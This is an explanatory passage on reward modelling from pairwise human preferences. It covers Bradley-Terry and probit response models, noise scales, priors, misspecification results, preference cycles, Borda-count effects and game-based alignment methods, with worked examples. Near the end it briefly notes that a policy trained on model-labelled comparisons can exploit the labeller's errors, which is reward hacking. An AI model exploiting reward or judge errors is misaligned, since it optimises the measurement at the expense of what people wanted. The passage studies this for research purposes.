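*RewardUQ* applies this test to several kinds of language-model reward model and extends it to ranges of probabilities. If answer A scores 1 ± 0.5 and answer B scores 0 ± 0.5, the probability of preferring A lies between 50% and 88%. The test penalises a range only if the observed frequency falls outside it. A uselessly wide range would therefore pass, so *RewardUQ* also counts how often each model is confidently right and how often confidently wrong.

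The language model's size and initialisation affected the results most. Most earlier studies started from a general pretrained model and could have done better with one already tuned for reward modelling. These tests compare predictions with labels, so a reward model can pass them while reproducing the labellers' shared mistakes. A model that is well calibrated on one set of answers may also be poorly calibrated on the unusual answers that reinforcement learning may produce, just as Bayesian REX's lower bound failed for the idle Seaquest policy.

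## The same answers under different models

All the systems in this table start from choices between pairs of trajectories, but they differ in what they infer from those choices and how they use those inferences.

| System | Unknown | Response model | What fixes the noise scale | Next question | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Target policy | Probit | Units of distance, with σ = 1 | Disagreement or expected belief change | MAP policy |
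| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Utility weights of length 1 | Random threshold between 0 and M | M, in units of utility | Expected utility of selection | Optimised for the inferred utility |
| Sadigh and colleagues, 2017 | Reward weights of length at most 1 | Bradley-Terry | Length limit and feature units | Volume removal | Optimised for the inferred reward |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Reward network | Bradley-Terry, 10% random answers | Only the penalty on network weights | Disagreement between three networks | Reinforcement learning |
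| Brown and colleagues, 2020 | Last-layer weights of length 1 | Bradley-Terry | Length of the weights | None, fixed rankings | Reinforcement learning |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Policy | Bradley-Terry | β, in units of log-probability | None, fixed comparisons | Trained directly on the answers |

### When the noise scale means something

In the Bradley-Terry and probit models, the probability of an answer depends only on d/σ, the score difference divided by the noise scale. Multiplying every score and σ by ten changes none of the probabilities, so no number of answers can determine σ and the scale of the scores separately. A value of σ describes the labeller only if something else fixes the scale of the scores.

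In Wilson and colleagues' model, the distance function affects how often a labeller is predicted to make errors. If a designer records positions in centimetres instead of metres and leaves σ at 1, the differences become a hundred times larger and the model predicts almost no errors. The distances also limit how consistent the model predicts a labeller will be. By the triangle inequality, one trajectory can't be closer to the target than another by more than the distance between the two. If two trajectories are 0.5 apart and σ is 1, no target policy gives either answer a probability above 69%. The probability that a labeller picks the same trajectory five times in a row is then at most 16% under the model.

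Akrour and colleagues fix the units by giving the weight vector length 1, so setting M to 0.5 means assuming that the labeller never errs when the margin is above 0.5.

The scale of a reward network's output is arbitrary. If Christiano and colleagues had set σ to 2 instead of 1, a fit without penalties would have produced rewards twice as large and the same predictions. They also rescale the rewards to a fixed spread before training the policy, which would have removed the difference in size. Their assumption that 10% of answers are random does affect the predictions, because it keeps the predicted error rate above 5% however large the rewards grow.

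A penalty on large scores makes their units matter again. With a normal prior of variance v on the score difference, doubling σ has the same effect on predictions as dividing v by four. The drift penalty for language models also makes the units matter, because doubling σ doubles the fitted scores, which changes the final policy as much as halving the penalty's weight β would.

### One pair, five answers

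Suppose a labeller sees the same pair five times and picks A four times. Without a prior, each response model fits best when it predicts the observed share of 80%. The fitted values differ only because the models use different units: a Bradley-Terry difference of ln 4, or 1.39; a probit difference of 0.84 with σ = 1; and a margin of 0.25 with M = 1 in Akrour and colleagues' model.

If 10% of answers are random, the fit must satisfy 0.9P + 0.05 = 0.8. This gives P = 0.83 and a difference of ln 5, or 1.61. The estimate is higher because, under this model, random answers account for part of the disagreement.

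A prior lowers the estimate. Put an independent normal prior with variance 1 on each score, so that the difference has variance 2. The log posterior is then, up to a constant,

4 log P + log(1 − P) − d²/4

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A. Its slope is zero when 4 − 5P = d/2, so the MAP estimate is about 0.90.

| Method | A wins four to one | A wins five to none |
|---|---|---|
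| Bradley-Terry fit | 1.39 | No finite value |
| Bradley-Terry fit, 10% random answers | 1.61 | No finite value |
| Bradley-Terry MAP estimate, prior variance 2 | 0.90 | 1.63 |

When A wins all five, both fits without a prior diverge, just as they do after a single answer. The 10% assumption can also make the fit diverge when the plain fit doesn't. If A wins 96 times out of 100, the plain fit gives a difference of 3.18, but the fit with the 10% assumption can't predict a share above 95%, so its estimate of the difference goes to infinity as the predicted share approaches that limit.

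### What the posterior adds

You can find the MAP estimate in the table without Bayesian methods by minimising the ordinary cross-entropy loss plus a penalty of d²/4, because this sum is the log posterior with its sign reversed, up to a constant. A normal prior of variance v always corresponds to a penalty of d²/(2v).

The methods differ only when a program keeps the rest of the posterior. We can compare the pair above with another for which the labeller chose A in 72 of 100 judgements.

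| Answers for A | MAP estimate | Probability that B is better | Information from one more answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.90 | 12% | 0.09 bits |
| 72 of 100 | 0.92 | Less than 0.1% | 0.007 bits |

A program that keeps only the MAP estimates would treat the two pairs almost identically. With the posterior, it can calculate that another question about the first pair is worth about twelve times as much as one about the second, and it can avoid acting on the first pair when a mistake would be serious. The posterior makes little difference to predicting the next answer. The probability that the labeller picks A from the first pair is 70% when averaged over the posterior and 71% from the MAP estimate alone.

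### A cycle from one labeller

Suppose a labeller prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. As with the three walking gaits, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same score, because a fit without a penalty matches each option's expected number of wins to its actual number, and each option has won one of its two comparisons. Each answer then has a probability of 1/2, so the three together have a probability of 1/8.

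If 10% of answers are random, equal scores still fit best, but it is also plausible that A scores far above B and B far above C, and that the choice of C over A was a mistake. Under this explanation, the answers have a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 4.5%. In the plain model, that probability shrinks to zero as the gaps between the scores grow.

If the labeller repeats the cycle exactly, the posterior under the same prior stays centred on equal scores and narrows. Using a normal approximation at the posterior's peak, the standard deviation of the difference between any two scores falls from 1.41 before any answers to 1.07 after one cycle, 0.49 after ten and 0.16 after a hundred. After a hundred cycles, the labeller has chosen A over B every time, but the model still predicts a 50% chance of that choice, with little posterior uncertainty. The posterior's narrow width does not reveal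 this error, but comparing the predictions with the repeated answers would.

### Small errors in the response model

A labeller whose preferences form stable cycles violates the response model badly. Milder violations are more common, and researchers have studied how much they can distort the inferred reward. Most of this work concerns demonstrations rather than comparisons, but the inference is similar. In both cases, a program assumes a formula for human behaviour and looks for the reward that best explains the data.

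Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in tasks with continuous actions, a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Given any dataset and any assumed model, they can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half of its largest possible value. However, the construction alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

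They also give a condition that rules out such cases. As a function of the reward parameters, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model. The condition fails in some simple navigation problems, but small model errors led to small reward errors in gridworlds and a lunar landing game, including in tests with human demonstrations.

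For a single score difference, the Bradley-Terry curve meets this condition if the difference is bounded. Its curvature is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at a tie and 0.045 at a difference of 3, so the guarantee weakens as the answers become more predictable. The curve with 10% random answers doesn't meet the condition over its full range, because it flattens out for very surprising answers. The fit may still be good, but it isn't guaranteed.

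In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to measuring the error by the distance between reward parameters, because a tiny reward and its negative are very close by this measure but rank all policies in opposite orders. They use a distance that is zero only if two rewards rank policies identically. By this standard, no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward is robust to small changes in behaviour.

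A near-tie illustrates the disagreement. With a reward difference of 0.01, the model predicts that the labeller picks A 50.25% of the time, and with a difference of −0.01, 49.75%, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse the order. Hong and colleagues count this as a small mistake. Skalse and Abate rescale rewards before comparing them, so a reversal counts fully even if the original difference was small. Their measure is more relevant when a program magnifies small differences, as can happen when it rescales a learned reward to a fixed spread.

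Skalse and Abate also prove that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. Suppose the true reward includes positive and negative terms of about 1,000 that cancel out at a discount factor of 0.99. At 0.98 they leave a remainder of 10 per step, which is much larger than ordinary rewards of 1. Excluding such rewards in advance might avoid the problem. A similar result holds for errors about how the environment responds to actions. Regret depends on both the discount factor and the environment's response, so methods that assume labellers judge by regret may have the same problem, although the theorems don't cover comparisons. A wrong noise scale, by contrast, is harmless in the standard model of noisy demonstrations, because it doesn't change how the inferred reward ranks policies.

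Knowing what kind of mistakes people make can matter more than knowing how many they make. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the standard noisy model when a person erred in some other way harmed reward inference much more than the errors themselves did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A program that assumes they plan ahead concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one.

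### Three consistent people

Pooled answers from several people can violate the response model even if each person is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people rank A, B and C as follows.

- Ana: A, B, C
- Ben: B, C, A
- Cleo: C, A, B

Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. If all three people answer every question, each option wins three of its six comparisons. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives the options equal scores and predicts that 50% of people hold each majority preference, when the true share is 67%.

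The fit gives the same scores for one labeller whose preferences form a stable cycle, for three people who disagree, and for someone with no preference. If the program records who gave each answer, it can fit a separate model to each of the three people and recover their rankings exactly.

Most pooled data doesn't form such a neat cycle. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that in general, if every pair is equally common in the data and the score can be any function, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. This is because the fit matches each option's expected wins to its actual wins. An option with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it must also have won more often.

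The Borda winner may lose a majority vote. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

| Option | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

A beats both B and C by three votes to two, but B gets the highest score. Without C, A would come first. So a reward model's preference between two good answers can depend on which other answers are in the dataset. Still, B may be the better compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five people rank A last.

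Siththaranjan and colleagues also compare the fit with average utility, using a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 20% of students value information about a grant for low-income students at 10, and the other 80%, who find it a slight nuisance, value it at −1. Its average value is 1.2, but it loses 80% of its comparisons. The fit does rank options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. No method can do so in every case from anonymous comparisons alone, because the answers don't show how much each person cares. Labellers also have a reason to misreport their preferences, since doing so can move the Borda count in their favour.

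Their remedy is to give each option a mean score μ and its own spread s. The probability of an answer becomes

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

This is the probit model with a noise scale that varies between options, so relative noise levels are meaningful even without fixed units. The spread represents disagreement, not posterior uncertainty, and unlimited data would not shrink it to zero.

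Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on comparisons in which some labellers judged how helpful a chatbot's answer was and others how harmless, without labelling the reward model's data to show which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Another version of the method, which predicts a probability for each of several score levels, reduced this to 13% when each answer was judged by the low end of its score distribution. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons of helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

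### Methods that allow cycles

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the single score. Their preference model reads two answers together and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

maximise over π: min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

The solution to this game between two policies is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy. In the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo, the solution is to choose A, B and C with equal probability. Any fixed choice would lose to another option by two votes to one.

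If 100 people hold each of the three rankings and one more person shares Ana's, A has slightly more wins than B or C. An optimiser with a Bradley-Terry reward and no drift penalty would then always choose A, although C beats A by 200 votes to 101. The equilibrium barely changes, with about 33.6% each for A and C and 32.9% for B. With a drift penalty, the reward-based policy would also stay close to its starting point, because the fitted score differences are tiny.

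The equilibrium mixes options only when no option beats all the others. In the five-person example, it chooses A every time, which leaves two people with their last choice. Game-based methods therefore replace the Borda count with a different voting rule, and whether that is fairer depends on the case. Even a mixed policy gives Ana her least preferred option a third of the time. If the program knows who is asking, it can do better by learning what each person wants.

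Munos and colleagues approximate the equilibrium by training the policy against a blend of its current and original versions, using the predicted probability of winning as the reward. This requires sampling from a second policy during training. They tested the method on summarisation, with a language model as the judge.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid the second policy with self-play preference optimisation, which samples several trajectories from one policy, compares every pair, and uses each trajectory's share of wins as its reward. One policy is enough because both sides of the game face the same problem. They prove that the average of the policies over training approaches an equilibrium. On simulated control tasks where pooled preferences formed cycles, their method consistently found the mixed solution,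 while the reward-model method always settled on a single behaviour. Their method also learned faster than reward-model methods when a single true reward existed.

This approach requires many comparisons. Ten trajectories form 45 pairs at every update, far more than a person could judge, so a trained model or a program has to answer. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies the idea to chatbots, and *S-SPPO* (2026) describes how an off-the-shelf model labels the sampled answers in that method. The policy can then exploit errors in the labelling model, much as it could exploit errors in a reward model.

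Models that read two answers at once are also slow at ranking. Comparing every pair of 100 answers takes 4,950 evaluations, whereas a reward model needs 100. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reduces the number of evaluations by giving each answer a vector instead of a single number. In the simplest version, answers are directions on a circle, and each beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. If A, B and C are a third of a turn apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On four datasets constructed to contain cycles, this model was 100% accurate, while Bradley-Terry reward models were 50% to 63% accurate.

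A fourth answer that beats all three can't be placed on the circle, because the three can't all lie within half a turn ahead of it. More dimensions help, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that no fixed number is enough for every cycle. They therefore add an ordinary score difference to the cyclic term, so that a clearly better answer can win through its score. With a small language model, this raised accuracy on a standard reward-model benchmark by 1.2% over earlier models.

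### How often preferences cycle

If three people each pick one of the six possible rankings of A, B and C at random, their majority preferences form a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that with three or more labellers, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the answers approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. They allow some answers to be more popular than others, with each person building a ranking by repeatedly picking an answer with probability proportional to its popularity. Under that rule, the choices of a very large population would follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the cycles come from taking majorities of a few people and don't show that the wider population's preferences are cyclic.

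The best recent evidence about people comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two chatbots. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots and finds more cyclic structure than sampling noise would produce under the Bradley-Terry model (p = 0.008). The votes come from many people and cover many prompts, so pooling them could by itself explain the result. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also analyses Arena votes and finds cycles among some chatbots, but one chatbot still beats all the others, so the cycles don't affect the choice of the best one.

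*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) also reports substantial intransitivity in real data. *TASTE* (2026), a paper on designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, proposes using the frequency of cycles to find out why people disagree. Five designers who ranked four graphics at random would produce a majority cycle 21% of the time. Cycles would be more common than that if the designers split into factions with consistent but unrelated tastes, and less common if they had a weak common order and differed only through individual noise.

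AI judges produce cycles too. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of long answers to questions, the rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains such cycles as a mixture of consistent rankings, with the model following different ones on different occasions. A person whose priorities shift between speed and smoothness could produce cycles in the same way. Asking them about the same three trajectories several times would help to distinguish a stable cycle, which would return every time, from shifting priorities, which would produce a consistent ranking in some rounds.
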